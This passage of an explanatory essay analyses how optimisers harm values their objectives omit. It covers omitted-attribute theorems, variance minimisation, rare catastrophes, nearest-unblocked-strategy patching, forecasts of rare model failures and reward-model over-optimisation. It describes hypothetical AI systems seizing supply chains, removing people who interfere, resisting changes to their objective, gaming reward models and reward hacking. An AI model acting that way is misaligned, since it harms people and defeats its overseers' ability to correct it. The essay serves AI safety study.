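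### When the loss has no limit

The loss in the example is modest because the attributes cannot fall below zero. Suppose diversity and well-being can become negative (a community can be at war with itself, which is worse than having no community), and each point below zero frees one unit of the budget. This changes the original formula, which squares each attribute, so negative values would use up budget instead of freeing it.

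If the system lowers C and D to −50 each, it has a budget of 200 for A and B. It can raise both to 10, for a stated score of 20 and a utility of −80. If it lowers C and D to −5,000 each, the stated score rises to about 142, ten times the maximum in the table, while utility falls to about −9,858. Adding diversity to the stated objective no longer prevents a large loss if well-being, the one attribute still omitted, can fall far enough. The system can take all 10,000 points from well-being, which leaves utility at about −9,826.

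Theorem 2 gives two general conditions for this. The first is that for every level of utility $u$, the possible states at least as good as $u$ form a *compact* (here, closed and bounded) set. This means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low minimum, so that things can get very bad before it reaches that minimum. If both hold, then for any given level of utility, a low enough minimum guarantees that full optimisation takes utility to that level or below. This is true whichever incomplete set of attributes the objective covers, and however the system searches.

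The proof extends the earlier one. The states with a utility of at least $u$ form a compact set, so one of them has the highest stated score in the set. Lowering one of that state's omitted attributes makes it possible to raise a stated one, which gives a possible state with a higher stated score than any state in the set. A system that keeps getting closer to the maximum score must therefore eventually pass the set's highest score, and from then on its utility is below $u$.

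Compactness can fail. If utility were $x + y$ and the budget were $x + y \le 10$, a system that optimised $x$ could lower $y$ forever while utility stayed at 10, because each unit of $y$ lost would be replaced by an equally valuable unit of $x$. Diminishing returns, which most goods have, usually rule this out. A tenth holiday home is worth less to its owner than the first home was, and certainly less than clean water. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, the attributes' contributions to utility and to cost are additive, and an extra unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed amount.

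A referee who reviewed Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS was less impressed, and paraphrased Theorem 2 as the claim that moving arbitrarily far is harmless only if one can move arbitrarily far without doing harm. That is a fair description of the logic, but the theorem is still useful because it shows which facts about the world we should check. The most important is how low each omitted variable can fall. A website with the least possible content diversity may be dull but tolerable. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies the model to an AI system in control of the whole economy. It lists freshwater, oxygen and survivable air temperature among the goods that such a system might leave out, and people die well before those reach zero.

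### Keeping things fixed, or updating the objective

The simplest remedy in the paper is to forbid the system from changing any omitted attribute. The designer defines the stated objective as the true utility with all the omitted attributes fixed at their present values. The two functions are then equal in every state the system is still allowed to reach, so increasing the stated objective also increases the true utility.

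In the recommendation example, this remedy prevents the gain as well as the loss. Keeping diversity and well-being at 7 each takes 98 of the 100 units, and the remaining 2 are just enough to keep revenue and engagement at their present level of 1 each. The system can't improve anything, so the designer stays at 16 points instead of reaching 20.

Another NeurIPS referee raised the deeper problem that the world changes by itself. If the objective doesn't mention the height of a growing tree, a system that must keep omitted attributes constant has to keep cutting the tree. The remedy as written works only where the system is the sole cause of change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that limiting a system's impact on a large and unknown set of attributes is hard, and people who design practical impact penalties have spent much of their effort on cases like the tree.

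The other remedy is to keep changing the objective. At regular intervals, a person looks at the state of the world and gives the system a new objective, keeps the old one, or switches the system off. Without further assumptions, this guarantees nothing. The system could raise revenue by 0.01 while cutting diversity by 100 and still improve its stated score, so the person's only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

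The guarantee holds again if the system is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only if it uses everything this frees to increase the stated ones. By Theorem 3, the person should then state the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivity, which are roughly the ones that matter most at the moment. Close enough to the current state, every efficient increase in the stated score also increases utility. At (1, 1, 7, 7) those attributes are revenue and engagement, so the designer's original objective was right at first, and the mistake was to keep optimising it beyond (5, 5, 5, 5).

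If the system changes the world slowly enough between reviews, the person can repeat this and be sure of an improvement each time, until the $J + 1$ most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. The contributor who summarised the paper for the Alignment Newsletter found it interesting that timing matters even when the system could later undo its changes. Wiener feared systems that move faster than people can respond, and such a system may leave the safe neighbourhood before the next review.

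Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. The person states only the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the system keeps all the others fixed. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the first objective might be A + C, with B and D held constant. Since A² + C² can be at most 50, the system maximises the sum by setting both to 5, which raises utility to 18. The second objective, B + D, leads the system to set those to 5 as well, which raises utility to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, given a concave utility function and a convex constraint (roughly, diminishing returns and rising costs), this procedure always converges to the best possible state.

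The procedure also demands a lot from the person. The referee who described the growing tree pointed out that finding the most sensitive attributes requires knowing the true utility function, and that anyone who knew it could give it to the system directly. This is slightly too harsh, because the person needs to know only what matters most near the present state, which is much less than the whole function. But people leave attributes out of an objective partly because they haven't thought of them, and they can't rank attributes they haven't thought of. The person must also keep the power to change the objective, which a capable optimiser may have a reason to prevent.

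### Goods that don't compete

Everything so far depends on the assumption that more of one good leaves less for the others. The referee who paraphrased Theorem 2 complained that such assumptions were "doing a lot of work" and that a casual reader might not notice.

The assumption is weaker than it looks in one respect, because the model allows some improvements without trade-offs. A person sleeping on the floor next to a perfectly good bed could become better off without making anyone worse off. In the model, this is a state inside the limits of what is possible, from which the system can raise several attributes at once. But a strong optimiser uses up this slack on its stated attributes, and can then raise them further only by lowering the omitted ones.

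If an omitted variable is not coupled to the score, Theorem 1 doesn't apply to it, because lowering it frees no resources for raising the score. It may still change as a by-product, and the details determine whether it rises or falls. Most of the world is uncoupled from a recommendation system's score, since such a system can't affect things like the water supply. A third NeurIPS referee objected in 2020 that engineers build AI systems for specific tasks and test each objective, so the model described an agent that didn't exist. That objection was reasonable for recommendation systems, but it is weaker for agents like the one that cancelled gym reservations, which could evidently affect things its user had never mentioned.

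*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that economists who study jobs with several tasks call two tasks *substitutes* if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and *complements* if it makes it easier. When tasks are substitutes, we should expect the same neglect of unmeasured work that Holmström and Milgrom described in teachers. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their result to AI systems. When tasks are complements, an optimiser has a reason to look after something that its objective omits.

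Suppose that a website has 10 units of effort and spends $d$ of them on the well-being of its community. The rest goes into advertising, and a contented community also spends more, so that revenue is

$$(10 - d) + 4\sqrt{d}$$

A system that optimises revenue chooses $d = 4$, which gives a revenue of 14, compared with 10 if it neglects the community. Although its objective omits well-being, the system provides more than the minimum because doing so raises revenue. It still provides less than the owner would want. An owner who values each unit of well-being as much as a unit of revenue would put all 10 units into the community.

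That protection lasts only as long as the coupling does. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers an economy in which an AI system values one kind of consumption and is indifferent to another that people need to survive. If producing the first unavoidably produces the second, people are safe until a technology can separate the two. The system then stops supplying the second, so humanity's expected lifespan after the AI takes over is the expected time until that technology arrives. If people need more than a bare minimum of the second good, the technology only has to reduce it below what they need, not eliminate it. The same could happen with the website if it found advertisers who pay just as well for the attention of miserable users.

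So the competition assumption fails for many goods today, and the model overstates the danger to them. But a system with strong search is good at finding substitutes that use fewer resources, so present complementarity is poor evidence about what a stronger system would do. Shah welcomed the paper as a formal version of several important ideas, but he has a more basic doubt about whether an outcome optimiser is a good default model of AI systems.

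### Every attribute included, with the wrong weights

The natural response to Theorem 2 is to try to leave nothing out of the objective. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines whether that would be enough. It takes up a criticism by Neth (2026), who found Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result insightful but objected that their model covers only objectives that omit attributes entirely. An objective can also include every attribute and still be simpler than what people value.

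In the recommendation example, a wrong weight can be worse than an omission. Suppose the designer includes all four attributes but gives revenue ten times the weight of each of the others. With zero as the floor, the optimum is about 9.85 for revenue and 0.985 for each of the others, and utility is 12.8, compared with 14.1 when diversity and well-being were left out. How much a wrong weight matters depends on the shape of the budget. When the budget limits the sum of squares, a weight of 1.01 on revenue hardly changes the outcome. If the four attributes instead had to add up to no more than 20, the optimiser would put the entire budget into revenue at that same weight.

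Cross and colleagues prove that objectives sensitive to every attribute can still be catastrophic under certain conditions, meaning that strong enough optimisation drives human value to its lowest possible level. They also study a simpler case with a finite number of states, where training guarantees only that the system and the humans agree about most of them. In their example, a program controls two switches at a railway junction. People value three of the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes the trains collide, at 0. The program assigns the same values to the first three settings but gives the collision a value of 1, so a strong optimiser with those values crashes the trains.

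If people regard no state as perfect, a training guarantee that allows the objective to be wrong about even one state permits a catastrophic objective. The more states people regard as perfect, the more errors the guarantee can allow without permitting catastrophe. These results describe what a guarantee fails to exclude, not how likely training is to produce such an objective. An error that makes the objective rate the worst state as the best would be unlucky. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model doesn't depend on such bad luck, because the shared budget determines which way the omitted variables are pushed.

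### Aiming for exactly fifteen

All the objectives above reward having more of something. Asking for a normal amount would seem safer. Armstrong examines this idea in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, using the example of an AI system that makes widgets. It can make 10 by working conventionally, 15 by working efficiently, 30 by inventing new methods, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry, and $10^{60}$ by taking over the world and converting everything it can to widget production. If the objective is to make as many as possible, the last plan is best. If the target is 15, working efficiently appears to be enough.

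The trouble is that factories are unreliable. Suppose that the objective penalises the square of the distance from the target, so that an output of $v$ scores $-(v - 15)^2$. For any plan $\pi$, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-(v-15)^2 \mid \pi\right] = -\operatorname{Var}(v \mid \pi) - \left(\mathbb{E}[v \mid \pi] - 15\right)^2$$

The last term is zero when the average output is 15, which sensible management can achieve. The other term is the variance, which measures how much the output fluctuates around its average and is zero only if nothing ever goes wrong.

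With invented numbers, an efficient factory that averages 15 with a standard deviation of 2 has an expected score of −4. If the system builds spare capacity and takes control of its suppliers, and the standard deviation falls to 0.1, the expected score rises to −0.01. Even a factory that always makes exactly 16 scores −1, which is better than the first factory. An ordinary target for output therefore rewards making the variance as small as possible, and Armstrong expects a system pursuing this to take control of supply chains and remove people who might interfere. He adds that this doesn't depend on squaring the error, because any score that peaks at 15 penalises spread around 15.

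A reader who commented on the post went further, arguing that almost any goal gives a system some reason to reduce variance, because a rival with different goals might take over the world first.

A range is easier to hit than an exact target. Suppose the system scores 1 for any output between 10 and 20 and 0 otherwise, and its output follows a bell curve with the same average of 15 and standard deviation of 2. Its expected score is already about 0.988, so complete control of the widget industry could add at most 0.012. An optimiser with unlimited means and no penalty for using them will still pursue that 0.012, just as the broom keeps pouring for its extra 0.009. But because the possible gain is so small, a penalty of 0.02 points for interfering with suppliers would stop it. A penalty of that size would not deter a system that gets a point for every widget. The designer would still have to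 anticipate interference with suppliers, and whatever else the system might use to steady its output.

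## Rare and distant catastrophes

In most of the examples so far, the plan almost always causes the harm, as when the robot takes the straight route and breaks the vase. People who ask for something also assume that nobody will risk a disaster to do a minor job slightly better. An outcome optimiser may take such a risk because its objective doesn't count the disaster, or because the harm would come too late or too far away to affect the score. Even when a task is nearly finished, drastic measures can still raise the score by making success more certain. A risk that is negligible for one action becomes serious over enough actions. These four mechanisms are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one can make another worse.

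### A disaster with no price

Suppose plan A completes a task with probability 0.9900 and plan B completes it with probability 0.9901, but plan B also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster as bad as failing a million such tasks. If the objective counts only task completion, B scores 0.0001 higher than A. If it also counts the disaster, B's expected loss is 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 failed tasks, a million times its expected gain.

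The quickest way to a spill might take a cleaning robot through a room full of sensitive electronics. Amodei and colleagues would prefer that the robot not carry a bucket of water into that room, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there.

The penalty for the disaster doesn't have to be accurate to change the choice. If the objective deducts $d$ points for the disaster, B is worth $0.9901 - 0.0001d$, which is less than A's 0.9900 when $d$ exceeds 1. A designer who thought of the disaster but underestimated it almost a millionfold would still get plan A. Rarer disasters need more accurate penalties. If the probability were one in a billion, the expected loss would be 0.001, still ten times B's gain, but the objective would have to deduct more than 100,000 points to favour plan A.

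Some disasters would also ruin the task. Suppose B has a 0.9901 chance of success if the disaster doesn't happen, and always fails if it does. B's overall chance is then 0.9901 × 0.9999 = 0.99000099, which still beats A by about one part in a million. The system counts the disaster, but only as one failed task instead of a million. Because it counts disasters that would ruin its task, an outcome optimiser can look careful. A program that runs a warehouse has reason to prevent fires that would stop deliveries, and those precautions also protect the people inside, but it has no reason to spend more on their safety than the deliveries require.

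### Harm that comes after the score

Suppose a program runs a chemical plant to maximise total output over the next ten years. Storing waste in cheap drums frees enough money to raise output by 1%, but the drums will corrode after fifteen years and poison the groundwater. The program chooses the cheap drums however bad the poisoning would be, because the leaks start five years after the period its objective covers.

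Scoring the plant over twenty years would not be enough by itself. The poisoning would then affect the score only if it reduced output, for example because the authorities closed the plant. If the closure eliminated the last five years of production, a quarter of the total, the program would act to avoid it. It could buy safe drums, or drums that are only slightly better than the current ones and last for twenty-one years. A cut-off date therefore excludes late harm from the score, and it also gives the system a reason to delay harm if delaying it is cheaper than preventing it.

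People do the same with distance in space. After the United States tightened its air pollution laws in 1970, power companies built taller chimneys, which lowered sulphur dioxide concentrations at ground level nearby. The gas travelled further and contributed to acid rain downwind.

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky points out that a nuclear weapon would move the user's mother away from the burning building even more effectively than a gas explosion. The Outcome Pump doesn't measure what happens to the rest of the city.

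### From 0.99 towards 1

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for an AI system building far more than its goal seems to need. A commentator for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies considers whether the designer could avoid this by asking for a fixed number of paperclips, such as a million, instead of as many as possible. Bostrom answers that a sensible agent would "never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed. Its senses or count could be wrong, so it has a reason to make more paperclips after the millionth, and perhaps to build an enormous computer to look for mistakes in its own reasoning. Soares's broom has the same reason to keep fetching water, because the cauldron might leak.

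The paperclips may all exist already, and the system is using resources only to reduce its remaining doubt. In Armstrong's widget factory, the system instead tries to steady an output that really does fluctuate. Suppose the paperclip system is 99% sure it has made exactly a million, and each recount halves the doubt. The first recount adds 0.005 to its expected score, the tenth adds about 0.00001 and the twentieth about 0.00000001. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so if recounting doesn't lower its score in some other way, the system never has a reason to stop.

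A deadline helps with part of this. If the task is to have a million paperclips by midnight, nothing that happens after midnight can raise or lower the score. The system can't gain by continuing past midnight, but it has the same reason as the program with the drums to leave problems for later. The deadline also doesn't limit what the system may use before midnight.

A designer could instead tell the system to stop once it is 95% sure of success. Bostrom replies that nothing guarantees it would reach 95% in a way people would find natural. He is right, but this is a weaker complaint, because the system would now be indifferent between the extravagant plan and the modest one, rather than preferring the extravagant one as it did under the original objective. The IEET commentator is unsure what to make of the exchange, because it is hard to say which far-fetched possibilities should count. *Superintelligence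 12*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter, lists as an open research question how to ask for ten paperclips without also asking for the whole universe to be used to make success slightly more likely.

### A million small risks

If each action has probability $p$ of causing a disaster, and the actions are independent, the probability of at least one disaster in $n$ actions is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each action carries a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a million actions is about 63%. Plan B, with its risk of 1 in 10,000, reaches the same chance after 10,000 uses. By then it has completed, on average, one more task than plan A would have.

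Independence is a strong assumption for copies of the same AI model. Suppose a million copies share a flaw, and a single event with a probability of one in a million would trigger it in all of them. The expected number of disasters is still one, but the chance of any disaster is only one in a million, and if the event happens there will be a million disasters at once.

The pursuit of certainty requires an outcome optimiser, but risk accumulates in any system that acts often enough and sometimes fails. Research on ordinary language models is therefore directly relevant. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that some requests are much riskier than others. If request $i$ has probability $p_i$ of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response in $n$ requests is $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$, which is the formula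 above with a different risk for each request. A few very risky requests often account for most of the total risk.

A test is likely to miss the rare requests that lead a model to cause harm. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request for one prompt in a hundred million. A test with a million prompts would probably include none of these, but ten billion uses would include about a hundred.

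Even when testers know what failure to look for, measuring its frequency can be impractical. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate that measuring a one-in-a-billion failure to within 10% would take about 100 billion ordinary runs, because that precision requires about a hundred failures. They also tested a and faster method, in which they altered the model to make the failure common and then corrected the estimate for the alteration. For events rarer than one in ten million, 128 samples from the altered model were enough to get within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated estimates, on average. However, they tested only small models (up to 2.6 billion parameters) and harmless events whose true frequency they could check, such as the appearance of a particular token (a word or part of a word).

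Jones and colleagues instead try to forecast failures from near misses. They estimate how likely each test request is to produce the harmful behaviour, then fit a straight line on a suitable scale to the ten likeliest to predict the highest probability among rarer requests. When the method used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of test sizes, it underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

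The line helps only if rare requests resemble the common ones. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, to forecast how likely a model was to begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompts was too low for all eleven models. They argue that a better forecasting method can't always fix this, since a model's behaviour on common prompts may carry little information about its behaviour on rare ones. They propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast, which greatly reduced the errors in a password-guarding game and in a simple grid world with traps.

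Developers have also tested predictions against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next response. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations, and their predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later found in real use. Their least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2. In a billion similar conversations, there would be 352,000 cases instead of the predicted 17,000. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might reduce.

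The detection threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000. A one-in-a-billion failure is 30,000 times rarer. The method is useful for finding faults that affect thousands of people, but it provides almost no evidence about a failure that would be disastrous even if it happened only once.

Asking the model how it would behave does not solve this problem. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that severe behaviours may appear only in a few unusual situations, which a model would struggle to imagine, just as testers struggle to find them by running it.

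### How people put a price on rare disasters

Amodei and colleagues describe avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, the costs that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. A standard answer is to make the decision-maker pay, as the law of negligence does after an accident. In a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that people are careless if they omit a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. Choosing plan A instead of plan B is a precaution that costs 0.0001 and avoids an expected loss of 100, so anyone who chose B would fail Hand's test by a wide margin.

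Liability has weaknesses that match the mechanisms above. One is that a company can't pay more than it owns. In the version of plan B whose disaster has a probability of one in a billion, full liability for a loss of a million tasks would cost the company 0.001 tasks in expectation, enough to deter it from taking the risk for a gain of 0.0001. But if the company's assets are worth only 10,000 tasks, its expected loss is 0.00001, and the risk is worth taking. The threat of bankruptcy therefore becomes a weaker deterrent as disasters get rarer and larger.

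Courts also struggle with harms that appear long after their cause. Some diseases caused by asbestos appear decades after exposure, when victims may find it hard to prove whose product harmed them. Johns-Manville, a large American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the many such claims against it. If a disaster leaves no survivors, there is nobody to bring a claim.

Insurance fills some of these gaps. An insurer can pay more than a small company, and it has a reason to demand precautions before it offers cover. Insurance works best when many small, independent risks accumulate, because the total number of claims is then fairly predictable. It works much less well if one shared flaw can produce a million claims on the same day. Insurers commonly exclude wars and nuclear accidents from ordinary policies, and the United States has capped the nuclear industry's liability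 for accidents since 1957.

In such cases, governments tend to rely less on making people pay for harm afterwards and more on rules set beforehand. Nuclear regulators require several independent layers of protection and continuous checks on the assumptions behind a plant's safety case, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). They also want the uncertainty in the estimate of remaining risk stated explicitly, because a good average can hide rare and severe failures.

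Liability, insurance and regulation act on the people and companies responsible for an AI system, not on the system itself. A company that fears being sued over a disaster has a reason to penalise that disaster in the system's objective, or to restrict what the system can do.

### Effort, discounting and neglect

A common objection is that effort uses time and resources, whereas Bostrom's system recounts its paperclips without any penalty. Even a small penalty soon ends the pursuit of certainty. If each recount subtracts a thousandth of the whole task's value, the system stops after three recounts, and if the penalty is a thousand times smaller, it stops after thirteen. Other work has a similar effect, because a system with a queue of tasks can usually gain more from starting the next one than from checking the last one again. A system with a yearly quota also has a reason to avoid drastic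 measures, since people who object to them might switch it off before it makes next year's paperclips.

Penalties for effort and resource use help only if they cover the resources the system actually uses. A system penalised only for its own electricity use still has no reason to spare other people's computers if it can take them over without penalty. Penalising effort can also worsen risks that the objective doesn't count. Precautions take effort, so if plan A includes a safety inspection that plan B skips, the penalty favours B even more. The same applies to distant harm, because safe drums cost more than unsafe ones. Accumulation is less of a problem if the penalty leads the system to take fewer actions, but not if it makes each action more careless.

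The objection that real systems discount the future, counting later gains and losses for less than immediate ones, is only sometimes reassuring. A system that gives little weight to the next century has little reason to prepare for it. But discounting shrinks the future penalties for seeking certainty along with the benefits, so it doesn't restrain a system whose objective doesn't penalise the effort. It also makes the problem of distant harm worse, because the system gives less weight even to a disaster that its objective penalises.

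How much less a distant disaster counts depends on the discount rate. At 5% a year, a correctly valued disaster would deter the system from plan B only if it lay within about 280 years. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, designers often discount by 1% at every step. At that rate, the disaster stops deterring the system if it is more than about 1,375 steps away, or 23 minutes at one step per second.

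Systems that learn by trial and error may also neglect tiny probabilities. To tell a success rate of 0.9901 from one of 0.9900 with reasonable confidence, a learner would have to try each plan about eight million times. Plan B would cause about 800 disasters in that many trials, so someone would presumably stop the experiment first. This weakens the argument that an optimiser will accept risks its objective leaves out, because such a learner has almost no reason to prefer B. It has no reason to avoid B either, so it may still pick it by chance. But an optimiser that calculates from a model of the world can find plan B's advantage without trying it.

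This objection applies more strongly to the pursuit of certainty. A learner that has succeeded in every one of a million trials gets no further reward for becoming more certain, so training does not push it towards extreme measures.

A learner that neglects tiny probabilities also neglects rare disasters that its designers deliberately penalised. Suppose that a plan has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of causing a disaster, and the objective correctly deducts a million points for it. A training run of a million trials has about a 99% chance of containing no such disaster, in which case the deduction never affects what the system learns. Language models are a partial exception, since they can learn from text about dangers that never arose in their own trials. The plan is equally dangerous whether or not the system has learned about the danger, and over ten billion uses it would cause about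 a hundred disasters.

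## Stronger search and ways to limit it

An optimiser that uses a model of the world can find plan B without trying it, but only if plan B is among the options it considers. A stronger search considers more options, both harmful and harmless. A simple statistical model shows how fast the damage grows as the search gets stronger, when high-scoring options tend to have side effects.

### The best of n plans

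Suppose a system draws $n$ plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score. Across all plans, the score and the side effect each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a higher side effect is worse. If their correlation is $\rho$, a plan with score $s$ has an expected side effect of $\rho s$, so for the chosen plan

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{side effect}] = \rho \times \mathbb{E}[\text{highest of } n \text{ scores}]$$

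The table assumes a fairly weak correlation of 0.3, which might come from a resource that the task shares with something else.

| Plans considered | Expected score | Expected side effect | Chance of a side effect above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1 in 7,500 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1 in 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 1 in 250 |

The average side effect grows slowly, because the highest of $n$ scores rises roughly as $\sqrt{2 \log n}$. Going from a thousand plans to a million adds about half a standard deviation to that average. The chance of an extreme side effect grows much faster, by a factor of more than a hundred from the top of the table to the bottom. If most of the damage comes from extreme cases, the average makes strong search look safer than it is.

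Stronger search is expected to do more damage only when a plan's score and its side effect are positively correlated. If the correlation is zero, the expected side effect stays at 0 however many plans the system considers, and if it is negative, the expected side effect falls as the system considers more.

### When the pattern changes at the extremes

A near-zero correlation between being drastic and scoring well doesn't rule out a system picking drastic plans, because the correlation mostly reflects ordinary plans. Suppose one plan in 100,000 is drastic, and drastic plans score 6 on average while ordinary ones score 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation across all plans is then only about 0.02. A system that takes the best of ten plans picks a drastic one about once in 10,000 attempts. With a thousand plans to choose from, it does so about once in a hundred attempts, and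 with a million, almost every time.

Researchers discuss such failures under Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four ways this can happen. The mildest is *regressional* Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height is imperfectly correlated with ability, so the tallest players tend to be worse than their height suggests, though still better than average. Statisticians can correct for this by lowering their estimates of the tallest players' ability.

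In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation reaches cases where the old correlation no longer holds, as with the drastic plans. *Embedded Agency* calls this harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up. A *causal* failure occurs when the measure and the goal share a cause, so raising one doesn't raise the other. Informative answers may tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it informative. An *adversarial* failure requires an agent that deliberately manipulates the measure.

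"Unforeseen maximum" is Yudkowsky's term for the highest-scoring option that nobody thought of. *Unforeseen maximum*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives the example of an AI system told to produce smiles. Its designers expect it to make people happy, but it can get more smiles by turning all the matter it can reach into tiny molecular smiley faces.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that if programmers forbid a bad option, the system will choose the most similar option that the prohibition doesn't cover. In its example, an AI system that maximises human happiness starts by telling jokes and helping landladies with the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so its programmers subtract 100 points for that. It moves on to cocaine, then a newly invented drug that isn't on the list of penalised drugs, then paying humans to administer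 heroin, and then an advertising campaign. After each patch it behaves well for a while, until further improvements give it new options.

Forbidding some kinds of drastic plan seems to work until the system considers more plans. Suppose drastic plans come in ten equally common kinds and the programmers forbid nine of them. The best of a million plans is then drastic a little under 60% of the time, down from almost always. If the system considers ten million plans, the best one is again drastic more than 99% of the time.

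According to Arbital, this problem arises only if the system is searching for whatever meets some criterion, the domain is too rich for people to describe all the neighbouring options, and the system lacks a full definition of what is valuable there. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, because a programmer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square is strategically equivalent to it. Chess is far too complicated for such a check, but it doesn't meet the third condition, because a program can recognise checkmate exactly.

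A commenter on the article agreed that maximising something subject to a list of patches "looks totally doomed", but he thought sensible developers would see this and build systems that don't maximise an explicit objective at all. In that case, the problem is a reason not to build explicit maximisers, but it is of little use for predicting what people will build. The reply was that any system that takes the maximum of something over a rich enough space will have the same problem. Companies offer some support for this, since they often respond to a new law by adopting the nearest practice that is still legal.

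### Over-optimisation curves

Language models let researchers measure how results change as optimisation gets stronger. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates people's preferences.

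Human judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised against a small model and scored the results with the gold model. They optimised either by having the language model write $n$ answers and keeping the one the small model scored highest, or by using reinforcement learning.

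To measure how much optimisation had taken place, they used the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*, which is zero if the optimised model produces answers with the same probabilities as the original and grows as the two move apart. For the best of $n$ answers it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for a thousand answers and 10 for 60,000. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that the gold score followed

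$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement, and $\beta$ how quickly the damage builds up. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.2 for $\beta$, quality under the first formula peaks when the system picks from about 1,400 answers, and falls back to its starting level at about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after looking at no more than a thousand answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

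They attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart and compared it to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes. Their formulas allow an unlimited loss in principle, but this extrapolates from experiments in which the answers became somewhat worse. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

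Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence in both, with a similar gap between expected and actual reward. The larger model was more capable but didn't exploit the reward model's errors more, which complicates the claim that more capable systems do more damage. This is weak evidence because they tried only two sizes, but it suggests that general ability can increase without stronger search.

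Larger reward models helped by giving smaller values of $\beta$, and once there were about 2,000 comparisons, adding more generally improved results. Collecting fresh human feedback during training should help too. Gao and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that dividing the optimisation into $k$ stages and training a new reward model for each raises the final score by $\beta d \log k$. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of updating the objective at intervals.

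Some newer training methods skip the separate reward model and learn directly from the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality, and may have made it worse. So over-optimisation can happen without a separate, explicit score.

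Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model, possible answers have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of them are relevant to a given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the expected improvement $\Delta$ satisfies

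$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The KL limit restricts how selective the system can be, and the data restricts how many answers it has any information about. The tighter limit determines the result. Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root law with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the humans, and the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They conclude that optimising a reward is much like choosing the best of a series of random draws whose values can be seen only through noisy comparisons.

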